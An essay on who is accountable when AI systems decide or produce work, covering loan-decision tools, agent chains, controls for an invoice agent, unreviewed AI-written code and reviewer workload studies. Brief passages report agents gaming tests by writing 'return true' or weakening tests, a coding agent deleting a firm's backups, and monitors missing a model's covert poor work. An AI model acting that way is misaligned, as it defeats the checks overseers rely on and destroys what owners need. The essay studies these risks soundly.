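"Human in the loop" usually brings to mind the assistant role. A radiologist wanted the software to warn her when its search for a bleed might be weak, for instance because of the thickness of the image slices or because the scan didn't resemble its training data. The help also has to suit the person, but the systems in the study gave experts and trainees the same thing. An expert may want a brief signal that supports or challenges a judgement they have already formed, while a trainee needs the reasoning spelled out.

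Workers have a harder time when the AI system is the arbiter. Automated underwriting systems approved or denied loans, and bank staff passed on the result. One banker said that customers don't ask the system why it turned them down, because "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer." A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. The officer could offer only an apology. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical or insurance problems or a natural disaster. Their experience suggested that the system had failed to account for what mattered in these cases, but they had little way to give it that feedback.

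Lee and colleagues call this accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that workers answer for outcomes that an AI system partly or wholly decided. The code reviewer, by contrast, has authority but not enough time, so fewer changes or more colleagues would help. More time would help a banker little without the power to reverse the denial or find out what caused it.

The manager role falls somewhere in between. A recruiting director could depart from the AI's recommendation, but said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." An approver in that position keeps the formal power to refuse, but each refusal brings a slight social pressure that agreeing does not. At the chain, a crew member wondered why the system always seemed to put the same colleague at the bar. Explaining one day's assignment could not settle that, since the complaint was about the pattern.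 The same worker missed the conversations with managers in which staff used to sort such things out.

The study shows that these situations exist but not how common they are. The people interviewed in each role came mostly from one sector, so the bankers' complaints might be about arbiter systems or just about banking. The researchers didn't interview the executives who chose the systems, the engineers who built them or the customers who received the decisions. Not all banks work this way, either. According to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, several people usually take part at different stages of a lending decision, and they often intervene instead of just watching the system's results.

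### Made-up reasons

A person with a duty to explain can also give an explanation that isn't true, a problem that neither study quite captures.

Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *'Let Me Explain'*, combined three long field studies of experts who still had to present decisions to others after AI had taken over making them. The first followed loan consultants at a large German bank, with visits and interviews between 2019 and 2025. The second followed seed sorters at a plant-breeding company from 2021 to 2023, and the third recruiters at a consumer goods company from 2018 to 2022. In all three, the researchers both interviewed people and watched them at work.

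The bank handed its loan decisions to an AI tool in 2017. The tool produced a page of reasons for each rejection, but the consultants often found them baffling. One consultant couldn't see why an applicant with an above-average income and no debts had an "unstable financial situation". So the consultants kept the screen turned away from the customer and supplied reasons of their own, such as a new income threshold or a bad credit history. In one meeting the researchers observed, a consultant blamed the customer's credit history. The customer said he had no outstanding debts, and the consultant insisted that there must be an entry he didn't know about.

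Mayer and colleagues call this "masking". The bank formally met the requirements of the named-owner view, since a particular person explained each decision, but customers could leave with an invented reason and perhaps try to fix a credit record that had nothing wrong with it. Most customers didn't argue, because they assumed the consultant knew best. The consultants rarely saw them again, so they had little chance to learn that the explanations weren't working.

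More time would not have helped much. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, studied what appears to be the same bank under a pseudonym, interviewing 53 of its employees and managers and 11 people at the company that supplied the tool. Only a few people at the supplier knew how the tool reached its decisions, and the supplier told neither the consultants nor the bank's managers. A consultant who escalated a strange rejection would have reached a boss who knew no more about it. Heilbrunn (2026), in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, argues that people usually discuss the transparency and explainability of such systems, but that the deeper change is to responsibility. The bank illustrates this well, since its tool printed an explanation every time.

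The bank took the decision away from its staff because it blamed high default rates on consultants who judged customers inconsistently and subjectively. An earlier version of the tool had only made recommendations, which consultants could ignore. If consultants could overrule the tool again, they might do so badly, and people who want reviewers to have real authority have to accept some bad decisions.

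The seed sorters did better, although they had no more authority than the consultants. Their machine sorted each seed immediately after assessing it, so they couldn't reverse its decisions. At first they masked too, telling the supply chain managers that a batch had failed because of its colour without knowing whether the machine had used colour at all. But they dealt with the same managers repeatedly, and one manager complained in a meeting that "color" didn't help decide where to ship the seed. So the sorters studied the machine's images until they could point to a feature and say it might mean late growth. This suggests that H depends on more than headcount, because people can learn to understand a system if they have time, access to its workings, and somebody who keeps asking for explanations.

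The recruiters had lost access to CVs and motivation letters, so they were recommending candidates based largely on a personality score. One manager asked whether a score of 59 was good. The recruiters spent four months working with the developers to design a clearer report, with benchmarks and suggested interview questions, and the managers liked it. The new report made the scores easier to use, but it gave the recruiters no new way to check whether a score was right.

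The study's main limit for this question is that it did not examine whether the experts' explanations were correct. Mayer and colleagues wanted to know how experts keep their standing with clients, so they looked at whether clients accepted the explanations. Even at the seed company, managers sometimes used a sorter's account to refuse a buyer a refund. The three tools were also predictive systems that each made one kind of decision, not agents carrying out a series of steps.

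### When agents pass work to other agents

When agents work in a chain, a person who answers for one agent may not be able to answer for the result. SmarterArticles reports on a conceptual framework called the "responsibility cascade", published in the journal *Digital Society* in 2026, in which moral responsibility is lost step by step in an agentic workflow. Unlike a responsibility vacuum, which can exist for a single decision, a cascade needs several. Suppose the firm splits its invoice work among three agents, each with its own named owner. One agent reads the invoice, one checks the supplier's bank details and one schedules the payment. After a fraudulent payment, all three owners may be able to show that their agent did something reasonable with what it received, even though nobody at the firm understood the payment.

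*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) accepts that it may be unreasonable to expect a user to audit an agent several handoffs away. It proposes "liability firebreaks", fixed points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human for new authority. Software can't pay compensation, so under the first option the company behind the agent would have to pay. The second option is an approval gate again, and if one person receives sixty requests a day, they again have six minutes for each.

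Some of the knowledge a signer lacks is missing from the whole firm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation using an AI system may not know about its risks. The supplier may withhold them, probably for commercial reasons. The supplier may not know about them either. Or a risk may arise only when several companies' products interact, so that it first appears in use. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This follows the same logic as the capacity view, though working out the shares for a single bad payment would take a lot of argument.

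### Taking responsibility in advance

Some philosophers think people are too quick to conclude that new technology leaves gaps in responsibility. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with it. On this view, people can assign responsibility for a machine beforehand, or take it on themselves, instead of waiting for an accident and then searching for somebody who controlled the machine.

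A person can owe an answer without being at fault, as Baum and colleagues argue of people who set agents to work. Kiener (2024) uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. It would be strange for the driver to say that the accident had nothing to do with him. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, disagree with Tigard about whether responsibility gaps exist but propose a similar remedy. They want the people involved in medical AI to voluntarily take some responsibility for its errors, even those for which they aren't strictly to blame.

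This reply is right about the sixty changes. Whoever sent them all to one reviewer had the authority to decide otherwise and enough time to work out that a six-hour day would leave six minutes for each. Nobody may be responsible for an individual change, but responsibility for the arrangement is still clear. Matthias's adaptive lift was a harder case because nobody could have predicted what it would do, whereas anyone can predict that a reviewer with six minutes per change won't check them properly.

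But accountability also includes explaining a decision and correcting it, and promising in advance to take responsibility doesn't make someone able to do either. The lorry driver can at least say how fast he was going and when he braked. A loan consultant who sincerely accepts responsibility for a rejection can't say why the system rejected the customer, and can't change the result. The promise mainly settles who will take the consequences, and a person who makes it without real control is close to volunteering as a moral crumple zone.

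The promise may also not be fully voluntary, since a consultant whose job is to deliver the tool's decisions can't easily decline to answer for them. Nothing in the reply limits how much one person may take on, and accepting responsibility for five thousand decisions is as easy as accepting it for five. To reflect what a person can actually check, an acceptance would have to cover a limited number of decisions. Our reviewer could take responsibility for twelve changes a day and send the other 48 back, and the firm would then have to slow its agents down, hire more reviewers or find some other way to answer for work that nobody has read.

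## The case for organisation-wide responsibility without approval of every item

Manufacturers have long been responsible for goods that nobody inspected individually. A company that makes a million light bulbs tests a few thousand, adjusts the machines when too many fail and replaces the bad ones that reach customers. People who hold the third view want firms to treat the work of AI agents similarly. The organisation would be responsible for the whole system and its results, and its staff would spend their time on limits, tests and repairs instead of approving each output. The advice to "govern the system, not the agent" reflects a similar idea.

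*The Responsibility Vacuum* reaches a version of this position by elimination. Romanchuk and Bondar see only two options for a firm that won't slow its agents to a pace reviewers can match. The firm can make someone answerable for a batch of decisions, or for the system, and accept that some of the decisions will be wrong. In the invoice case, a finance supervisor might answer for each Friday's payment run. Or the firm can let the software act on its own authority and treat the consequences as the organisation's liability. They admit that the second option only formalises the vacuum, because still nobody understands a given decision, and that the legal frameworks for it barely exist.

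A supporter could reply that nobody needs to understand every decision if the wrong ones are few, small and easy to fix. Whether a firm can keep them that way depends on its controls.

### Running the invoice agent without signatures

Suppose the firm receives 5,000 invoices a month and sets a simple risk tier that lets Heath Ledger pay any invoice of up to $2,000 by itself. If 4,000 invoices fall within that limit, managers approve the other 1,000. With 100 hours a month, they could spend six minutes on each of those, compared with 72 seconds if they had to approve all 5,000. The firm could also require a manager's approval for other reasons, such as a new supplier or a change of bank details, whatever the amount.

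A limit on each payment doesn't limit the total. A fraudster who learned of the limit could send fifty invoices for $1,900 each and collect $95,000. So the firm also limits payments to each supplier to $5,000 a week. The agent would then pay two of the fake invoices and stop at the third.

Each month somebody in finance draws 100 of the 4,000 automatic payments at random and checks them against the delivery records. If a share p of the payments is wrong, and the checker recognises every wrong payment, the chance that a sample of n contains none of them is roughly:

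(1 − p)^n

If 1% of the payments are wrong, the probability that the sample contains no wrong payments is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Here is the same calculation for other error rates and sample sizes.

| Share of payments that are wrong | Wrong payments a month | Chance that 100 checks find none | Chance that 300 checks find none | Chance that 1,200 checks (a year of 100 a month) find none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
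| 1% | 40 | 37% | 5% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.5% | 20 | 61% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 90% | 74% | 30% |

Checking a small sample for longer can work as well as checking a bigger one when the fault is common, but a fault that affects one payment in a thousand could easily go unnoticed for a year. The table also makes errors look easier to catch than they are, because it assumes that the checker has the right evidence. The discount agreed by phone for the office chairs, for example, appeared in neither the order nor the delivery record. If half the errors are like that, the 0.5% row applies when the true error rate is 1%.

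Reviewers can learn a lot about the agent by sampling its payments, but sampling gives any particular payment very little protection. If they check 100 of 4,000 payments, a given mistake has a 97.5% chance of falling outside the sample.

Still, the firm might sensibly accept this. If the average overpayment is $150, the 40 mistakes cost $6,000 a month. Checking all 4,000 payments at ten minutes each would take about 667 hours and, at $40 an hour, cost nearly $27,000. Checking the sample costs about $670. Full checking would only pay for itself if the average mistake cost more than about $650. The spending limit keeps any single mistake below $2,000, but it wouldn't have helped with the forty laptops or the sixty chairs, since both invoices were well above the limit and would have gone to a manager, as they did before.

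The firm can also use the sample to decide when to suspend the agent, for example whenever four or more of the 100 payments are wrong. At the usual 1% error rate, chance alone would trigger a suspension in fewer than 2% of months. If the rate rose to 5%, the chance of a suspension in the first month would be about 74%.

Updates to the agent need their own controls. IT can first test a new version on several hundred old invoices for which finance knows the right answers. It can then release the version in stages, starting with 50 of the week's 1,000 small invoices and checking all 50. If the update gets one payment in ten wrong, the chance that all 50 look fine is only 0.5%, and the firm has about five bad payments to chase instead of a hundred. A fault affecting one payment in a hundred would go undetected at this stage about 60% of the time.

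When a stage fails, IT rolls the agent back to the old version, which may take minutes. Recovering the money takes longer, so the firm might hold each payment for two days before it leaves the bank. The firm also has to prevent the agent from destroying anything a rollback needs. PocketOS couldn't simply restore its database, because the coding agent had deleted the backups too.

A cap on throughput would stop an agent that normally pays 200 invoices a day if it suddenly tried to pay 600. Romanchuk and Bondar compare the situation to high-frequency trading, where regulators introduced circuit breakers only after automated trading had gone wrong.

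### Code that no human reads

Some software teams have gone much further than a $2,000 limit. StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to companies' systems, set up a three-person AI team in July 2025. The team's two main rules are that humans must not write the code and must not review it (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*).

The team soon ran into trouble with tests because an agent could pass a narrow one by writing "return true", which does nothing useful, or rewrite any test stored with the code. So the team wrote "scenarios", which describe how a customer would use the product from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. It built imitations of services such as Slack and Okta so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour without touching the real services. It estimates the share of runs that would probably satisfy a user,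 with AI models helping to judge, instead of recording a simple pass or fail.

McCarthy's account doesn't cover who is responsible for a fault that gets through all this. A later essay from the team, *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), says "You're still on the hook for what ships" and places that responsibility "one layer up", with the people who design the process. The essay is also more cautious than the two rules. It favours letting routine work through but making risky work wait for a human. Each change should also come with evidence, including a failed run from before the fix, a successful run from after it and a note of anything still uncertain.

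*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a similar experiment by a team at OpenAI. In five months the team built an internal product of about a million lines of code through roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), and the company's Codex agent wrote all of the code. Engineers may review the pull requests but don't have to, and agents do nearly all the reviewing. Few checks can block a change.

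Lack of time can't be the whole reason. The team averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, and at 30 minutes each an engineer could read them all in under two hours. Careful reading might well take much longer, though, because a million lines over 1,500 pull requests averages more than 650 lines each. The team also lost some of the time it saved. For a while it spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop", before handing most of that work to agents as well.

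Lopopolo's reason is that in such a system "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." That is plausible for a test product whose users are mostly colleagues, but much less so for a payment that has left the bank. The case for dropping approval seems to depend at least as much on how easily a firm can undo a mistake as on how many decisions its agents make.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that StrongDM uses the same kind of technology to write the software and to judge it. A human tester is useful partly because they make different assumptions from the programmer. If the AI that writes the software and the AI that tests it tend to miss the same problems, running more scenarios may just repeat the same oversight.

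The article also asks who would be liable if an unreviewed module failed, and notes that AI-built products still come with the old "as is" terms, which disclaim nearly all liability. This is a serious problem for the third view. If a company tells customers it takes responsibility for the whole system but its contract rules out paying for any damage, it has removed the reviewer without accepting liability itself. Stanford Law School suggests that a confident vendor could offer a warranty tied to its test results, but says nobody has done so, partly because insurers have no way to price one.

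### Rules that still require a reader

OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* conflicts with StrongDM's second rule, though OWASP's guidance isn't binding. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, wants a human owner for every AI-generated change. A developer must approve the change before it is merged, the approval should mean that they reviewed and understood it, and an AI reviewer's approval doesn't count. Taken literally, OWASP's rule would cap throughput, since a team could merge only as many changes as its developers can understand.

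Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, chose a looser policy. Its members voted in August 2026 on eight proposals, one of which would have banned AI-written contributions outright. The ban lost to "none of the above" by 257 votes to 144. The winning text in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. Under it, contributors should understand, review and test AI output before submitting it, and they are accountable for the result. Debian encourages them to disclose that they used AI but doesn't require it.

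*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) groups Debian with OWASP as requiring human review of every pull request. But Debian's resolution doesn't ask for a second person, so the contributor who prompted the agent can be the only human who reads the code. For automated changes across many packages, Debian asks for prior discussion and a human overseer who remains accountable for the process and its output. This is close to batch ownership, but Debian still expects someone to review the material.

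### Anthropic's figures

The practice matters more as AI writes more of the code at the companies that build AI. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company needs before selling shares to the American public. *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that a revised version of the filing puts Claude's share of contributions to the company's codebase in September at over 90%, and the daily amount of code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 average.

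An engineer who spent ten minutes a day reading new code in 2024 would need seven and a half hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same speed. Human review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic when Claude was writing 80% of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

These figures show who wrote the code but not who is accountable for it. The filing's cover names the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, as the people who receive legal papers for the company. That gives a court someone to contact about Anthropic as a whole, but it doesn't link any engineer or team to a particular change.

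According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, an estimate the company plans to update regularly. Claude does this under human supervision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* pairs the estimate with a measure of how well the company can oversee its agents and intervene in what they do.

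Anthropic also plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices and report incidents. The third view favours this kind of accountability, in which the company as a whole has to explain itself to outsiders with internal access. An evaluator who found a badly run experiment would still need somebody at Anthropic to explain it, and the 26% figure doesn't identify that person.

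### Agents as lions and dogs

If the organisation is to be liable, there must be a legal test for when. A 2026 proposal from Harvard would classify AI agents for liability much as English law classified animals.

Under the old common law, the keeper of a lion or any other animal classed as wild by nature had to pay for the harm it did, however carefully they had caged it. The keeper of a dog or another normally tame animal had to pay only if they knew that particular animal was dangerous, or if they had been careless. The Animals Act 1971 kept a version of this distinction.

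In office software, an agent that can delete a production database or move unlimited sums might count as a lion, while one that files invoices for the right budget owner would be closer to a dog. This distinction supports the third view because a person harmed by a lion-like agent doesn't need to find out which employee was at fault. The company pays and can work out individual responsibility internally. It also has a good reason to remove powers the agent doesn't need, because doing so may move the agent into the milder class.

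The analogy has two weaknesses. First, an animal's species is fixed, but a filing agent can become a payment agent when somebody in IT changes its permissions, so the classes would have to follow an agent's permissions instead of its name. Second, if a firm is liable for a tame agent only once it knows of a fault, a firm that never checks a sample of the agent's work may be better off than one that does. A court could fix this by treating the firm as if it knew whatever reasonable checks would have revealed.

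### Gaps in the tests and in the incentives

Automated tests cover only what somebody thought to specify. Suppose the firm tests each new version of Heath Ledger on 500 old invoices. If nobody recorded short deliveries, the test set will label some overpayments as correct, and the agent can score 100% while repeating the laptop mistake. StrongDM's scenarios have the same limit, since a person or a model has to come up with each one. *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* also acknowledges that its imitation services can come to behave differently from the real ones.

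OWASP warns that agents also sometimes make a failing test suite pass by deleting or weakening tests. Keeping the tests where the agents can't reach them prevents most of this. Monitoring the agents also helps but isn't dependable, since OpenAI found in November 2026 that its monitors mostly missed covert poor work by one of its models.

Having a person check a random sample is probably the best defence against unspecified faults, because someone who opens the delivery records may notice something that no test was designed to catch. But this checking is easy to neglect. If the finance department as a whole is responsible for $6,000 of monthly losses, the 17 hours of checking will slip in a busy month without anyone deciding to stop it, and the agent will go on paying invoices. Newman and colleagues cite research by Alami and colleagues that found a related effect among programmers, where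 AI review tools weakened the shared sense of accountability that came from reading one another's code.

Thompson's old remedy of appointing particular people to watch over an organisation's structure would help. The firm could name who draws the sample, who must stop the agent when four payments in a hundred are wrong and who sets the $2,000 limit. It could also charge losses from automatic payments to the budget of whoever sets that limit, which would give that person a reason to lower it when losses rise. Supporters of a named owner may say, with some justification, that this is their own view. But here each person answers for a control they can operate, and the company takes the blame for an individual wrong payment that is missed.

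That division works well when the company also bears the loss, but less well when other people do, as when a bank lets an AI system reject loans and samples 2% of the rejections. The applicants never agreed to the error rate, and 98% of those wrongly rejected will fall outside the sample, so the bank would also need to give applicants a way to have the decision reviewed by a person who can reverse it.

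## Whether AI breaks up the work or shifts it to reviewers

A named owner, a reviewer or an organisation can answer for a piece of work only if somebody can explain why it is the way it is. AI might just shift the effort of working that out from authors to reviewers. Authors would spend less time writing, reviewers would spend more time reading, and a firm could cope by paying for more reviewers' hours. It would be worse if AI broke up the work, so that the reason for a decision was left in a closed chat window and nobody at the firm ever knew it. Extra hours wouldn't help much then, because reviewers would have no way to find the reason.

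Most of the evidence comes from software teams, because a pull request leaves a dated record of who wrote it, who commented and who approved it.

### How one pull request comes apart

After the trouble with the laptops, the invoice firm's IT department decides to connect Heath Ledger to the delivery records. Marta, a developer, takes the job and has a coding agent write the change. Bills for cleaning and electricity never have a delivery record, so the agent makes the code treat a missing record as a full delivery. The firm can then pay those bills, but it will also pay for any pallet of goods that the warehouse forgot to log.

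Marta doesn't mention that she used an agent, so Tom, the colleague who reviews the change, can't tell whether she chose this rule or never noticed it.

Newsrooms have the same problem. For *Can GenAI Move from Individual Use to Collaborative Work?*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 journalists, editors and managers at regional Chinese news organisations, all of which had started their own AI projects. Journalists often used chatbots such as DeepSeek and Qwen for drafts and summaries, but mostly did not disclose it. A manager compared the journalist's hidden conversation with the chatbot, and the chatbot's own hidden workings, to "two black boxes stacked on top of each other". One editor, who could not tell which drafts contained AI text, said, "I have to check it as if they did." Editors therefore spend extra time even on articles that a person wrote unaided.

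People had good reasons to hide their AI use. One journalist compared using AI to "cutting corners when no one is watching", and another expected his editor to think he wasn't taking the job seriously. Ye calls the result a "dark forest of effort", in which workers conceal their own methods and see only the finished work of others. Some office workers even seem to take pride in hiding their AI use. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) found in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* that people saw being able to remove signs of AI use as proof of expertise, and that colleagues learnt less from one another as a result.

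Newsroom managers had their own reason to keep AI use unofficial. One pointed out that without a policy, everyone knows the journalist is responsible when something goes wrong, whereas under a published policy the journalist could reply, "I was just following the policy." This is convenient for managers, but it depends on the newsroom not knowing how its articles are produced, and a junior journalist complained that it let organisations "offload risks onto individuals". The interviewees all used AI, and 17 of the 27 came through the researchers' own contacts, so the study is much better evidence of how the secrecy works than of how common it is.

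Back in the IT department, Tom asks Marta why a missing record counts as a delivery, and she doesn't know. If she had written the line herself, she would have had to think about the cleaning bills first and could have told him about them. A developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed said he now gets answers like "AI just did this and I left it like that."

Marta pastes Tom's question into the agent. The agent adds a warning to the log whenever a record is missing, and the comment looks resolved, but the invoice still gets paid. Tom is now instructing the agent through Marta, and her involvement only adds delay. An interviewee who had been through something similar described "zero responsibility on the authors", and another said of his own reviewing, "I'm just a pass through back to these LLMs." Nobody learns from Tom's comment, either. A human author might remember it next time, but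 the agent will probably make the same choice next month unless somebody adds the point to its instructions.

Each round also adds code. A change that might have taken 60 lines now has 400 across nine files. Tom reads the first few files of the revised version carefully and skims the rest, so he doesn't notice that the rule about missing records is still in the seventh.

A month later, another developer asks an agent for a monthly report on short deliveries. The agent finds Marta's code and reuses it, so goods that the warehouse never logged appear in the report as delivered in full. Finance sees hardly any short deliveries and raises the limit for payments without a signature from $2,000 to $5,000. A developer told Newman and colleagues that language models repeat existing patterns, including bad ones. Ahmed and colleagues use the term "false convergence" for fluent AI output that leads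 people to accept a flawed conclusion too early. The finance team's case is particularly bad because the report seems to confirm that the payments are right, when both depend on the same line of code.

### How often reviewers run into this

Newman and colleagues have the largest body of evidence on how common these problems are. They interviewed 24 developers, most of whom they chose for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 people in July and August 2026. The study took place at a large multinational software company, evidently Microsoft, where most of the research team works. Respondents who had been in the job before AI-written code arrived compared the periods before and after. Here are some of their answers, leaving out those who saw no change.

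| Reviewer's experience since authors began using AI | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large or touched too many files | 60% | 13% |
| Keeping up with the volume and pace was difficult | 56% | 22% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code looked right but was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
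| The change lacked evidence of testing | 34% | 34% |
| I lacked information I needed about the author's intent | 31% | 33% |
| The same kinds of mistake kept appearing | 24% | 32% |
| Replies or revisions didn't address my comments | 24% | 31% |
| The description didn't give me enough context | 20% | 47% |

The question about whether keeping up had become harder or easier had 825 answers. The others had about 240 to 320 each.

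The most lopsided results concern workload, which suggests that effort has moved to reviewers. Descriptions of changes have improved a good deal, but authors are worse at explaining their changes when asked. Agents writing the descriptions could explain both results. An agent would have written a very good description for Marta, but Tom couldn't have learned from it what she understood.

But reviewers didn't report a clear rise in missing information about intent, and they met fewer repeated mistakes and ignored comments than before, two problems the interviewees had complained about. Newman and colleagues suggest that the interviewees were unusual: they were senior people with a lot to review, and some worked on old codebases where AI does badly. That seems plausible, so the most vivid stories about careless authors may come from the people who deal with the most of them.

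AI also helps with reviewing. Among respondents who had used it for this, 78% said it improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it made them worse, while 68% said it made reviewing faster and 11% said it made it slower. But none of the four measures of AI use in review was associated with less difficulty keeping up, and people who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than people who hadn't.

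The tools probably didn't cause that difficulty. Overloaded reviewers have more reason to try them, and one interviewee built his own review agent because he could otherwise have spent eight hours a day on reviews. The rest may come from an increase in changes that outweighs the time AI saves on each one. For example, a reviewer who needs 30 minutes for each of 12 changes a day spends six hours reviewing. If AI cuts each review to 24 minutes but the number of changes doubles, the total rises to more than nine and a half hours.

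These findings are all self-reported. Only about 9% of those who received the survey gave usable answers, and people fed up with AI-written code may have been more likely to reply. "More often" could mean slightly more or ten times more. Respondents were also comparing the present with their memory of a time before AI-written code, when they may have had different jobs. Reviewers don't know when they have missed a bug, so the 78% figure reflects people's feeling that their reviews are better, which is weak evidence that they are.

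### Output and delay at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses company records, which don't depend on anyone's memory, to follow 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers estimate that AI raised output by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1. They can't be more exact because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

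The company's pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while its pool of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

It helps to turn those percentages back into numbers. For every 100 pull requests at the start there were about 310 at the end:

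| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a human reviewer's comment | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review at all | 11 | 99 |

People therefore commented on more pull requests than before, and the increase roughly matches the growth in the number of reviewers. This fits Romanchuk and Bondar's assumption that a team's capacity to check work grows only with the number of people checking. Nearly all pull requests beyond that capacity received either an approval without comment or no human review. Pull requests with no human review increased about ninefold.

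Changes that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer than other changes to get from the first human review to merging, after the researchers allowed for author, month and size. The labelled changes may have involved harder tasks, so AI may not have caused the delay. Reviewers didn't ask for more rounds of revision on these changes, so they seem to have spent longer waiting or taken longer to understand.

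The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. That is reassuring about crashes and other obvious faults, but the reversal rate would miss Marta's rule, since nobody reverses a change that seems to work. The company was also close to an ideal setting for AI, with a lot of new code and no limit on what developers could spend on the tools. Other firms might see a smaller increase in output, and so less extra work for reviewers.

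The extra work came disproportionately from heavy AI users. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Heavy use may partly reflect that someone was already speeding up, but a few prolific authors can evidently create a lot of work for reviewers.

### Who pays for unclear work

A reviewer's workload depends on more than the number of changes. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and proposed the term "reviewability debt" for the burden on reviewers when a pull request looks complete but leaves its intent, scope, testing or ownership unsettled. Reviewers feel this burden immediately, through extra checking, repeated questions and a longer queue, whereas technical debt causes problems later for whoever maintains the code.

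The debt doesn't depend on whether the code is correct. Tom could spend an hour confirming that a change does exactly what it should, when a five-minute explanation from the author would have saved him most of that time.

Reviewers seem to expect this burden from AI-written changes. Respondents considered a refactor, which tidies code without changing what it does, and assumed it had passed its automated tests. 52% would probably accept it without further explanation if a person wrote it, but only 20% would if AI did. For documentation updates, the figures were 85% and 67%. The real gaps are probably smaller, because the question about AI always came second and its wording drew attention to missing human explanations.

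Respondents often put off reviewing AI-written changes that had a vague or generic description (65%) or were very large and hadn't been divided up by the author (51%). Only 19% said they applied the same entry criteria to everybody's work. Many of those who answered a question about effort also said they matched their effort to the author's, giving careful feedback to authors who had visibly worked on a change and a quick safety check to those who apparently hadn't. This is understandable, but it means a careful author who used AI may get a worse review than they deserve.

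Observed behaviour is less clear. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of nearly 279,000 review conversations, in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The company records showed no difference. Reviewers on some projects may respond to a puzzling change by asking again, while those on other projects spend longer reading it.

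Outside software, a similar problem has been called "workslop". Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, defined it as AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance, and Gizmodo quotes their complaint that it "transfers the effort from creator to receiver". They surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers in August and September 2025. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions*, 40% had received workslop in the past month, and each incident took about two hours to sort out. Respondents estimated that 15.4% of the work content they received was workslop, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*.

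BetterUp, which ran the survey with a Stanford laboratory, sells coaching as a way to get more out of AI, so it benefits if managers find these numbers alarming. It estimates that workslop costs $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. But $186 a month for all 10,000 employees would be about $22 million a year. The two figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received any workslop.

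A bigger weakness is that the recipients had to guess what came from AI. If an editor in a small newsroom can't tell whether a colleague used a chatbot, an office worker probably can't reliably identify which 15.4% of their reading came from one. There is also no figure for how many empty memos people received in 2019. The survey shows that many workers believe colleagues are passing effort on to them, but it can't show how much of that is new.

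### Handoffs that AI removes

AI can also keep a task with one person. At the company with the doubling target, the 42 managers in the analysis by He et al. opened about 86% more pull requests after they started using AI, a larger gain than any group of engineers had. A manager who fixes a small bug herself doesn't need to write a ticket, explain the problem to a developer and wait until the developer is free. The analysis didn't include a count of handoffs, so how many disappeared is a guess. Someone still has to review the manager's code, which may be the first she has written in years.

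In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 44% also agreed that authors discuss the design of a change with them less in advance than they used to, while 20% disagreed. Interviewees said an agent can build a trial version so quickly that discussing the design first seems unnecessary, and one engineering manager wanted his team to settle design and code in a single pull request. Skipping the discussion saves a meeting, but the reviewer may then hear about the design only after somebody has built it, when objecting is more awkward.

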